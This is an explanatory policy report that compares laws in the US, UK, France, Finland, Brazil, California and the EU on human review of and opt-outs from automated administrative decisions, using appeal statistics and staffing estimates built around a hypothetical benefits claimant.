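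The taxpayer has 60 days to request an abatement, which means cancelling the extra tax. If the request arrives in time, the IRS must cancel the tax, whether or not it thinks the taxpayer is right. To collect the money after that, it has to use the ordinary deficiency procedure, which lets the taxpayer go to the Tax Court. The IRS can't seize property or sue for the extra tax during the 60 days.

A taxpayer who misses the deadline loses the guaranteed cancellation and, with it, the chance to contest the correction in the Tax Court before paying. She may have to pay and then claim a refund. The right is therefore much less useful to people who don't understand the notice. The Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act, which became law in December 2025, requires notices to describe the error, show the calculation and display the deadline prominently.

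This is a fresh decision on request. A complaints function could handle the cancellation, because a clerk needs to check little more than the date, but the new decision needs an examiner who can ask for documents and judge what they prove. If the IRS has too few examiners, the tax stays cancelled until one gets to the case. The staff shortage therefore hurts the agency rather than the taxpayer, which is rare in this field.

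The arrangement works well for a bill but would help Marta less. Cancelling her refusal would leave her with an undecided claim and no money, and the agency could take months to decide it. A taxpayer whose refund the IRS has reduced is in a similar position because she is also waiting to be paid. A benefits agency could copy the American incentive by making provisional payments from the day of the request until a caseworker decides. This would give the agency a reason to keep enough caseworkers, but it would also pay some people who do not qualify and might struggle to recover the money.

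### The British safeguards

British law now requires human review of many automated decisions but does not specify how thorough the review must be. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted, an organisation must give people information about significant decisions taken solely by automated means. It must also let them make representations, "obtain human intervention" and contest the decision. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to the lawyer Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They replaced a general ban, with narrow exceptions, on such decisions.

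The article doesn't specify whether the human has to decide the case again or only check the result, and it makes no provision for payments during the review. The draft guidance is more specific and requires a review that could change the decision. Reviewers should have discretion, authority to alter the outcome, and access to all the relevant data and original facts that the system used. They should also consider any new evidence from the person affected. A reviewer who followed this guidance would read Marta's payslips and could average her pay, which comes close to a full merits review.

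Other parts of the draft fit a smaller operation. Its description of reviewer training covers the system's outputs, limitations and risks but doesn't explicitly mention the benefit rules a caseworker would apply. Organisations also need a way for people to challenge decisions, which the ICO says "doesn't have to be complicated" to set up or run.

The two passages can be reconciled, since a simple web form could lead to a highly skilled reviewer, and simplicity is good for claimants. But a manager who wants to use the complaints team could quote the reassurance and treat the description of the reviewer as an ideal. The wording of the guidance partly supports that reading. The regulator generally uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects organisations to do unless they have a good reason not to. The review, the possibility of change and the one-month limit are all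 "musts", while the reviewer's training and authority are "shoulds". Even so, a clerk with no power to alter a decision could hardly conduct a review that might change it, so an agency that relied on its complaints team would at least have to give someone in it that power.

In its draft, the ICO asks human reviewers to examine any "reconsideration of the decision" before the organisation puts it into effect. An agency might read this puzzling line to mean that the software can reconsider Marta's claim and a person can then approve the second result. The other criteria, especially the one on new evidence, count against that reading.

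The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations that add to the safeguards or specify measures that don't satisfy them. Ministers could use this power to rule out reviews by staff who cannot decide a claim. They can also define what counts as meaningful human involvement in the original decision, and a loose definition would exempt many decisions from the safeguards.

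The safeguards might not cover Marta anyway, because the ICO may not count applying a fixed income limit as a decision. If it did, hers would be significant enough, since the ICO lists a refusal of housing support among decisions with a legal effect. The safeguards may cover only a minority of government systems, though a single system can decide a very large number of claims. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a count by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, of at least 55 automated tools in use by UK public authorities in November 2025. Ten of them made decisions that affected people's legal rights or entitlements, or were similarly significant.

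The Act has a separate version of the safeguards for law enforcement. A police force can withhold them where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected doesn't have to ask for this and may not know about the decision. The force therefore needs enough staff to reconsider every such decision, even if few of the people affected would have objected.

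The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May, and its list of planned guidance, *Technology*, gave "Winter 2026" for the final version. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, an ICO (2026) report on online advertising still described the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The impact assessment presents the guidance as an interim solution until a statutory code is ready, so the description of a proper reviewer could change when the guidance is finalised and again when the code replaces it.

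As well as using Article 22C, British benefit claimants can generally ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider a decision and then appeal to an independent tribunal, whether a person or a program made the decision. For these benefits, social security law probably does more than data protection law to ensure that a person can decide the claim again.

### Human review as a condition of automating

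France and Finland allow agencies to automate decisions only if people can have a human review the result. When the French parliament debated full automation in 2018, some senators wanted a stricter limit that would let agencies use algorithms only in cases that called for no discretion. The Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement*, a summary of their proposal, argued that an automated decision may fail to account for circumstances that nobody had programmed the algorithm to consider.

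The law that reached the Conseil constitutionnel did not contain that limit. Its opponents argued that agencies would give up their power to assess individual situations. The court upheld the law because the agency defines the rules and criteria in advance, and because of the accompanying conditions. Agencies can't rely solely on an algorithm whose workings they have to keep secret, one that uses sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, or one that rewrites its own rules without their control and approval.

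The ban on sensitive data prevents an agency from fully automating decisions on disability claims that require medical information, so the agency must keep people for that work whether or not anyone appeals.

The review condition requires that people be able to bring an administrative appeal, which the agency must decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm ("sans pouvoir se fonder exclusivement sur l'algorithme"). A text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, described this as the same right of appeal that applies to any administrative decision. Parliament thus used a procedure that agencies already had to run, and presumably already had staff for.

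The word "exclusively" makes the requirement fairly weak. An official who looked at Marta's payslips and averaged her pay would clearly comply. An official who reran the algorithm, checked that the name matched and signed the result would have a much weaker case, but could claim to have relied on something besides the algorithm. A court can also review the decision and may order the agency to disclose how the algorithm works.

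Human review can also fail when the agency doesn't answer an appeal. Under general French administrative law, an appeal left unanswered for two months counts as rejected, so an understaffed agency could let appeals expire without anyone opening them. Claimants could argue in court that such a rejection breaches the rule against relying solely on the algorithm, since no person considered the case, but they would have to bring the lawsuit themselves. A right to a human answer is much stronger where the law treats an unanswered appeal as successful, or at least requires the agency to reply.

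Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority can automate a case if it requires no individual judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. Under the second option, a Finnish caseworker could decide whether to average Marta's pay and let the software calculate the result. Unless the decision grants what the person asked for, they must also be able to request rectification free of charge, and the authority can't decide that request automatically.

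Rectification is an ordinary procedure in Finnish administrative law through which the authority can change its decision, overturn it or reject the request. The official who handles the request therefore needs the power to decide, which a complaints function lacks. Because of the restriction on individual judgment, the authority also needs caseworkers for the more difficult claims from the start, and it can use the same people for rectification. An agency whose claims are all simple might satisfy the Finnish rule with a handful of officials.

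Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests, but it does not require a human reviewer. The original 2018 text specified review by a natural person ("por pessoa natural"). The government removed those words by a provisional measure at the end of that year. Congress then tried to restore a version of the requirement, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in 2019 and the veto stood.

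An organisation can therefore answer a request for review under Brazilian law by running the claim through the same software again, or through a second program that checks the first. This could correct a data error, and could even find inconsistencies across thousands of files better than a tired clerk would. But if neither program can take account of four-weekly pay, Marta would be refused twice and never reach anyone who could approve her claim.

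Brazil's other remedies still apply alongside the data law. Under the federal administrative procedure law, people can generally appeal within ten days, first to the authority that made the decision and then, if it doesn't change the decision, to a higher one. A federal agency may need officials to handle those appeals, but Article 20 alone doesn't require it to have caseworkers or a complaints team.

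## How laws let an appeal take the place of an opt-out

Brazil kept the right to a review of automated decisions but dropped the requirement that a human do it. Lawmakers elsewhere have more often kept human review but only after the decision, so people who could once refuse an automated decision in advance can now only challenge it later. Britain and the US federal government have made this change, California lets businesses offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, and the European Union is debating a related change. These four cases may be too different to amount to a single trend.

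### Britain, 1998 to 2025

Section 12 of the Data Protection Act 1998 offered both forms of fallback. A person could write to an organisation at any time to stop it from basing significant decisions about them solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The letter was a standing opt-out because it also covered later decisions. Marta could have sent one to the rent agency before she filled in a form.

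If someone had not sent a letter, the organisation had to tell them when it made such a decision. The person then had 21 days to require the organisation to reconsider or to decide again by other means, and the organisation had another 21 days to reply with the steps it would take. If it failed to comply, a court could order a new decision.

However, a benefits agency could probably avoid both halves of this. From the start, section 12 exempted decisions that legislation authorised or required, as it does for most benefits, provided that the organisation either granted the person's request or took steps to protect their interests. The Act's example of such a step was letting the person make representations. An agency that invited Marta's comments could therefore have ignored her opt-out letter.

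The GDPR took effect in May 2018, while Britain was still an EU member. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Section 14 of Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 supplied the safeguards for decisions authorised by law. The organisation had to tell the person in writing that it had made an automated decision. The person then had a month to request a reconsideration or a new decision not based solely on automated processing. The organisation had to comply and report the outcome, normally within another month.

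Article 22 determined whether a British agency could automate a decision, and section 14 set out what the agency had to do for the person afterwards. In the ICO's view, an agency could automate a decision only if it had legal authority, a contract or consent. But the ICO's guidance at the time did not require the authorising law to mention automation explicitly, so an ordinary power to pay benefits might have been enough.

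Benefit claimants could no longer opt out by letter in advance, but they were arguably better off than before. The 1998 Act had exempted many decisions made under legislation, whereas section 14 was written specifically for those decisions. It also let claimants request a new decision with meaningful human involvement. Marta could have insisted on one, and her agency would have needed someone able to make it.

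The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in Britain, which made section 14 redundant. Most automated decisions no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions. People now rely on the safeguards in Article 22C, which do not include a right to demand a new decision that is not solely automated. The loss of that right may affect an agency's staffing more than the loss of the advance opt-out in 2018.

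The new rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. An agency can fully automate a significant decision that uses such data only if it meets one of two tests. The first is that the person explicitly consents. The second is that a substantial public interest justifies using the data, and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. A disability benefits agency might well meet the second test.

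The right to request a new decision also survives in the part of the 2018 Act that governs the intelligence services, but the 2025 Act narrowed it to decisions whose process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" the result. A decision would fall outside that right if an official had a chance to reject the result, even if the official never used that chance.

### Washington keeps the appeal

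On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for what it calls high-impact AI. Where appropriate, agencies must still give people affected by AI-enabled decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal. They no longer have to offer an opt-out or notify people adversely affected by AI.

Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two texts in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found surprising continuity. The definition of AI is the same, chief AI officers keep their role, and agencies must still stop using a system that doesn't meet the minimum practices. The new memorandum is about a third shorter, at roughly 9,700 words, and Friedler and Selbst concede that it is often hard to tell whether OMB cut a passage to change policy or just to save space.

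They are more confident about the opt-out and the notice. They read the "targeted removal" of these two requirements as a move away from individual rights and redress and towards risk regulation, in which an agency manages the dangers of a system as a whole. This fits with the new memorandum keeping testing, impact assessments and monitoring. But the memorandum also keeps appeals, which are a form of individual redress, so the move is only partial. Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum and is not neutral, though anyone can check the deletions.

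The opt-out may have been easy to remove because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had not specifically called for it. The order instructed OMB to require certain practices from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where appropriate. The list, which Friedler and Selbst quote, includes notice that an agency is using AI, and human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. It does not include an opt-out, so OMB apparently took that from the Blueprint on its own initiative. This can't be the whole explanation, because OMB also dropped part of the notice requirement, which was on the list, and President Trump had revoked the order by then. Many agencies already ran appeals, and few had a separate queue for people who refused AI, so OMB kept the requirement that was probably easier to meet.

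Removing the notice also weakens the appeal. If a federal agency refused Marta's claim, she would normally get a letter, since other laws require agencies to tell people about many adverse decisions. But the letter might not mention AI, so she would have less reason to ask what data the AI had used. If a model had merely moved her claim to a slower queue, she might get no letter and never find out there was anything to appeal.

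A later OMB memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, deals with buying language models and did not restore the opt-out.

### California lets businesses choose

California's privacy rules apply to businesses, not government agencies, but they are unusually explicit about letting an appeal replace an opt-out. In 2020, voters approved a ballot measure that required the state to write rules on opting out of automated decision-making. The regulator's board adopted them on 24 July 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare that a business makes without human involvement.

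Suppose Marta applies to rent a flat from a company that falls under the rules, and its software rejects her because of the same misleading wage record. The company must normally let applicants opt out of the software, but section 7221(b)(1) removes that duty if they can appeal to a human reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* sets out the conditions. The reviewer must analyse the software's output and any other information relevant to changing the decision, including whatever the applicant submits in support. The reviewer must also know how to interpret and use the output, and have the authority to change the decision.

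A complaints function could not meet these conditions. The reviewer would have to consider Marta's payslips and could let her have the flat. But the only expertise the rule explicitly requires is an understanding of the software's output, not the ability to assess tenants without it. An earlier draft required a "qualified" reviewer, but the regulator deleted the word because the rule now lists the relevant qualifications.

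The regulator argued that the exception gives businesses flexibility in addressing people's concerns about automated decisions. It said the conditions were meant to stop businesses without adequate human review from using the exception.

The regulator's draft also had an exception for security, fraud prevention and safety, like the fraud exemption in M-24-10. The final rules drop it, partly because a business that doesn't want fraudsters to opt out of its checks can offer everyone an appeal instead. This is an improvement for honest people whom a model flags by mistake, since M-24-10 denied them an opt-out from AI used solely to detect fraud. Fraud detection is probably the best argument for letting an appeal replace an opt-out, because an opt-out could defeat the system's purpose.

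A business does not have to offer an opt-out, or an appeal in its place, when it uses software for admissions, hiring, or allocating work and pay, provided that the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The draft would also have required the business to evaluate the software and put policies and training in place, but the regulator removed those requirements to give businesses a more flexible standard.

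The final rules also omit a notice that the draft would have required after an adverse decision, so California, like OMB, came to rely more on appeals while dropping a notice that could have prompted them. Businesses must still explain their use of the technology beforehand, including how to appeal if they don't offer an opt-out, but an applicant may not remember that explanation by the time a rejection arrives.

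Businesses can choose whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. A company that has automated all its decisions would need to set up a manual process before it could offer an opt-out, so it will probably prefer to review only the decisions that people contest. In early December 2026, the deadline was still weeks away, and it was not yet known how many businesses would choose the appeal.

### A European ban that looks like a right

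Lawyers spent years arguing over whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. If people have to invoke it, the article works much like an opt-out, and Marta's agency could automate every claim except those of people who object. If it is a prohibition, caseworkers must decide every claim unless one of the three exceptions applies.

The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right that people invoke rather than as a ban. It gives people "the right not to be subject to" such decisions, and it appears in the same chapter as rights that people exercise by request, such as access to their data. A separate EU directive on police data uses the word "prohibited", so legislators evidently could have written Article 22 as a ban.

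The structure of the article favours reading it as a prohibition. One of its exceptions is for explicit consent, which an organisation would hardly need if it could automate decisions freely until someone objected. A prohibition also protects people who don't know that software is deciding about them. European data protection authorities adopted this interpretation in guidelines finalised in 2018.

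The EU's Court of Justice agreed with them on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also described Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

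The ruling makes it harder for an agency to rely on a token official. If Marta's agency bought a risk score from another organisation and nearly always followed it, the score could count as the automated decision even if an official signed every refusal.

However, Article 22 explicitly guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision only where an organisation relies on a contract or consent. A benefits agency will usually rely instead on a law that authorises the automated decision, and that law only has to include "suitable measures" to protect people. National legislators therefore have some choice over those measures, which helps explain why French, German and Finnish claimants have such different routes to a human.

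### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, consisting of the three existing exceptions to that right. Under the proposal, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In another paper, EDRi (2026) argued that the looser test for contracts would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also described the current article as a general ban and criticised the proposal for making automated decisions easier.

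The criticism of the contract test is stronger, because a bank could more easily claim that it needs to automate loan decisions if it didn't have to show that its staff couldn't make them. Replacing the right with a list of permitted cases seems to matter less, since a rule that permits automated decisions "only" in certain cases still prohibits them in all others. But courts sometimes interpret a reworded rule differently, and an organisation could argue that legislators had meant to soften the SCHUFA ruling. Benefits agencies would see little immediate change, since they mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the proposal leaves largely unchanged.

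The proposal may not be adopted in this form. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began drafting its own version early in 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22, and welcomed this. By June, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) recorded five compromise texts, so the final version may differ from the first draft. The European Parliament's committees for civil liberties and industry published a joint draft report that month. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

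The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's report on the position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. Talks can begin once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026) expects in February in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. That would be too late to meet the EU heads of government's call for agreement by the end of 2026. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies as the court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

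### How far the four cases agree

Britain and the US federal government both removed an advance right to refuse and kept some form of human review. California still has an opt-out, but businesses can offer an appeal instead. The EU fits this pattern least well, because Article 22 was a prohibition rather than an opt-out under the SCHUFA ruling, and EU legislators may yet leave the article's structure unchanged.

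British benefit claimants probably had better access to a human decision after 2018 than before, even though they had lost the opt-out. Some countries still let people refuse automation. German taxpayers have kept their opt-out, and South Korea created a right to refuse companies' automated decisions in 2023.

Even so, none of the four has replaced an appeal with an opt-out since 2018. M-24-10 came closest by requiring both for AI that affected people's rights, but its opt-out lasted about a year.

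### Cost, speed and flexibility

The usual argument for replacing an opt-out with an appeal is cost. An organisation that offers an opt-out has to maintain a manual process alongside the automated one, without knowing how many people will use it. In 2021, a British government taskforce on regulatory reform recommended scrapping Article 22, partly because organisations had to maintain these manual processes. Most respondents to the government's consultation opposed removing the article, and ministers decided to rewrite it instead. The EU proposal also aims to reduce compliance costs, especially for businesses, although the Commission says it does not intend to weaken people's protections.

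Appeals can also be faster overall, because caseworkers don't spend time on claims that the software would have approved. California's regulator argued that appeals also give organisations more flexibility, because they can build human review into their existing process.

Critics can reply that these benefits go mainly to the organisation. Marta gets her refusal within seconds but then has to wait for a review, whereas a caseworker could have approved the claim the first time. An appeal also relies on the claimant to notice the mistake. California's flexible rules likewise let a business decide whether an applicant can avoid the software, although the ballot measure had called for rules on opting out.

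The argument about cost depends heavily on what the appeal involves. If reviewers have to decide contested claims again in full, the agency still needs caseworkers. It then saves money only if fewer people appeal than would have opted out, or if each appeal takes less time. The agency can do without caseworkers altogether only if the law allows people who could not have decided the claim themselves to review the decision.

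## How many people use each route, and how many staff it requires

To compare the workloads of appeals and opt-outs, an agency needs to know how many people use each. Good official statistics exist for appeals, although many cover decisions that humans still make or help to make, and there are very few statistics on opt-outs.

### How often people challenge a decision

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British disability benefit. Officials at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decide claims, usually after a health professional has assessed the claimant, so the decisions are not automated. Claimants must ask for a reconsideration before they can appeal to the tribunal.

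Between January 2021 and December 2025, the department made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment in England and Wales, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). By March 2026, claimants had asked it to reconsider 20% of these initial decisions and had appealed against 7%, and the tribunal had overturned 3% of the initial decisions at a hearing.

These are shares of all decisions, including the 54% that awarded the benefit, so take-up among people with a reason to object is higher. If only refused claimants had requested reconsideration, about 43% of them would have done so. The real figure must be lower, because people who receive an award can also ask for a larger one.

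Many people give up between reconsideration and appeal. The department changed the award in 16% of completed reconsiderations, and 34% of all completed reconsiderations led to an appeal. So roughly six in ten claimants who gained nothing from a reconsideration stopped there, though some of the recent ones may still appeal. The department conceded 19% of appeals before a hearing, and claimants won 65% of the cases that the tribunal heard.

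The tribunal decided 20,000 appeals at a hearing across all benefits from April to June 2026, the latest period available, and 60% went in the claimant's favour, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Claimants won 67% of PIP hearings but only 45% of those about Universal Credit, which is closer to Marta's claim because it includes help with rent.

In the United States, people appeal less often and win more often. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that people on Medicare, mostly older Americans, can choose instead of the government's own coverage. The insurers require advance approval for many treatments. Some use AI to review these requests, but the statistics don't separate automated denials from those made by staff. In 2024 the insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed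 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF.

Few denials were appealed, even though a doctor's office, which knows the rules and has the medical records, can appeal for the patient. The share appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health.

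KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures, from 2025, but only for the largest insurers. Their Medicare Advantage plans denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The share of denials that people appealed is not available, because insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they receive. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of denials on appeal may have received no appeals.

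Appeals can be common. Germany recently revalued its land and buildings for a new property tax. By 28 July 2025, owners had objected to 13.9% of the new valuations at the tax office in Kleve and 27.7% at Düsseldorf-Altstadt, according to the tax administration of North Rhine-Westphalia (Finanzverwaltung NRW, 2025). Objecting is free, and many owners probably did it as a precaution, in case a court struck down the valuation rules. The figures don't show how many of the valuations were fully automated.

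### How often people opt out

No government seems to publish how many people ask for a caseworker before an automated decision. Germany ought to have the best data, since its tax returns have for years had a text field where taxpayers can ask for a caseworker to look more closely at a particular legal question. The field appeared twice on the 2017 income tax form and also on some VAT forms, according to *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, a notice from the national chamber of tax advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer).

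The published figures show only the share of income tax assessments that software handled alone. It rose from 12.9% in 2022 to 16.7% in 2024, according to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). Officials dealt with the other 83% in 2024. Some of those returns had an entry in the text field, and the tax offices' risk software picked out others. The figures don't separate the two groups, so they don't show how many returns officials handled because of a text entry.

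Members of Baden-Württemberg's state parliament asked in December 2025 whether taxpayers could get a person to intervene in automated processing. The state finance ministry replied in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) that the fully automated share was 18% in 2025 and that tax offices respect rights such as data access and objection. It did not mention the text field or say how many people use it.

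In a survey published in October 2025, 20% of people who had ever filed a German tax return had used paper for their latest one, down from 25% a year earlier, according to *Zwei Drittel haben ihre Steuererklärung elektronisch abgegeben* (2025) by Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry. This share does not show how many people had their returns assessed by an official, because the tax office can enter the figures from a paper form into the same software it uses for electronic returns and assess them automatically.

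Opinion surveys are also a poor guide to how many people would opt out. The ICO cites a government survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers increasingly making important decisions without human input. Many of them might still not opt out, because doing so could mean a much longer wait for a decision.

It is hard to guess whether more people would opt out or appeal. Opting out can be as easy as ticking a box, but applicants who think their income is low enough to qualify have no reason to expect a refusal, so they may not bother. Appealing takes more effort, but people who have been refused know what they stand to gain.

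### Why people stay silent

Some people don't appeal because they agree with the decision. An applicant who earns €3,000 a month and reads that the limit is €1,800 has nothing to dispute. Others want to object but don't, often because of what researchers call administrative burden, which is the time, effort and stress of going through a procedure.

Marta would have to work out why the agency refused her, find the deadline, collect her payslips and write a letter, perhaps in her second language and after a late shift. She might also worry that an objection would draw attention to the rest of her claim. Automation can make this harder because, as the ICO notes, people often don't know what data the system used, and it may be unclear how to challenge the decision. KFF describes appeals as complicated and time-consuming for patients and their doctors.

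Waiting is also part of the burden. In April 2026 a PIP reconsideration of a new claim took a median of 43 days. Benefit appeals that the tribunal closed between April and June had been open for 37 weeks on average. Someone who went through both stages could wait ten months, by which time a tenant in Marta's position might have borrowed the rent or moved out. Giving up may be sensible if the disputed amount is small.

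An agency can reduce the burden on claimants by sending cases to the next stage itself. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. A PIP claimant who loses a reconsideration has to start a separate appeal. If PIP cases were referred automatically, the tribunal would receive many that now end at reconsideration, including some strong ones, and would need more staff.

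Agencies have an incentive to leave the form difficult, because they have one fewer review to do each time someone finds it too hard to complete. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that claimants are satisfied. The ICO makes a related point that when automated decisions go wrong, the delay and stress often fall on the individual rather than the organisation that chose the system.

### What a high success rate leaves unknown

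Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 380,000 of the roughly 470,000 denials that people appealed, or about four in five. That rate may not hold for all denials, because nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong, and the appeal statistics alone can't narrow that range.

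The people who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the patient's records clearly support the treatment, and an adviser with ten clients and time for three appeals will probably choose the three strongest. This would make uncontested denials sounder, on average, than appealed ones. But some people with excellent cases don't appeal because they are too ill or can't read the letter, and their denials make the uncontested group less sound on average.

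The evidence is mixed on whether people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. KFF reports 2022 figures for the government's own Medicare programme, which requires advance approval for only a few services. People appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals, as one would expect if only people with strong cases appealed. Among the big Medicare Advantage insurers, however, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest success rate, at 51.0%. So there is no simple way to estimate from the appeal rate how strong the unappealed cases are.

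A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the patient's doctor later supplied. German tax offices granted about 1.9 million objections in 2021, or 63.4% of those they settled, according to Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (2022). Many of those taxpayers had probably found a missing receipt or noticed an error of their own. The percentage also leaves out assessments that nobody contested, so it doesn't measure how often the offices get assessments wrong.

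An auditor might record no error in Marta's case, although a caseworker could have approved her claim by averaging her pay. The error rate for automated decisions depends on whether cases like hers count as errors.

How the review works also affects the result. In Northern Ireland, claimants who attend an oral hearing are more likely to succeed. In the year to March 2026, 58.2% of them did, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*. This may be partly because people with strong cases choose to attend. An organisation's incentives may also matter when it reviews its own decisions. In 2025 the large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, but 47% in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. Only Medicare Advantage has automatic referral to an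 outside reviewer, which the US health department's inspector general has suggested may encourage insurers to review the first appeal more carefully.

Reconsiderations changed about 3% of initial PIP decisions, the department conceded a further 1% before a hearing, and the tribunal overturned another 3%. Challenges therefore changed about 7% of all decisions, or slightly fewer if some claimants succeeded twice. This is a rough minimum for the share that would have changed if everyone had challenged their decision, but the actual share is unknown.

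To estimate how many uncontested refusals are wrong, an agency could have caseworkers decide a random sample of them again. The caseworkers would have to contact the claimants, since evidence like Marta's payslips would not be on file. A thousand reviews at four hours each would take 4,000 hours, less than three people's work for a year. If 10% of the sampled refusals turned out to be wrong, the true share would probably be between 8% and 12%.

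The sample is useful only if officials examine it properly. German tax administrations test their risk software mainly on randomly selected returns. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* found that officials had handled some of these returns badly and had no specific rules on how thoroughly to check them. It concluded that the data might not be a reliable basis for national decisions about the software.

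With automated decisions, the reason an appeal succeeds can be more informative than the success rate. If Marta wins because she had two paydays in one month, every other claimant paid every four weeks will also have two paydays in one month about once a year. The agency could search its wage records for others it refused for this reason and contact them, even if none had appealed.

### Turning requests into staff

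An agency can estimate its staffing needs by multiplying the number of cases that reach a person by the hours each one takes, then dividing by the hours a worker has for cases in a year:

Opt-out staff = N × o × h / H

Appeal staff = N × d × a × r / H

N is the number of cases a year, and H is the number of hours each worker can spend on them after leave, training and meetings. Staffing for the opt-out also depends on o, the share of people who opt out, and h, the hours it takes to handle a whole case. Staffing for appeals also depends on d, the share of decisions that are adverse; a, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal; and r, the hours each review takes.

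An invented benefits agency has 200,000 cases a year, and each employee works 1,500 hours a year. A caseworker might need an hour for Marta's fairly simple claim, but the agency's average case takes three. Its software refuses 20% of claims, or 40,000 a year. A reviewer needs half an hour to check the data and the rule, or four hours for a full merits review. The merits review takes longer than a caseworker would have needed to decide the claim originally, because the reviewer also has to read the software's record, hear the claimant's objections and answer them in writing.

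| How people reach a human | Cases a year | Hours per case | Staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers decide every case | 200,000 | 3 | 400 |
| 4% opt out | 8,000 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.1% opt out | 200 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 5% of refused claimants appeal, quick check | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5% of refused claimants appeal, full merits review | 2,000 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 30% of refused claimants appeal, full merits review | 12,000 | 4 | 32 |

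An opt-out can need far more or far fewer staff than an appeal, depending on how many people use each. At a 4% opt-out rate, the agency needs 16 caseworkers. Merits reviews need a third as many people if 5% of refused claimants appeal, but 32 if 30% appeal. If the agency hides the opt-out and only 0.1% use it, the opt-out needs less than half a post.

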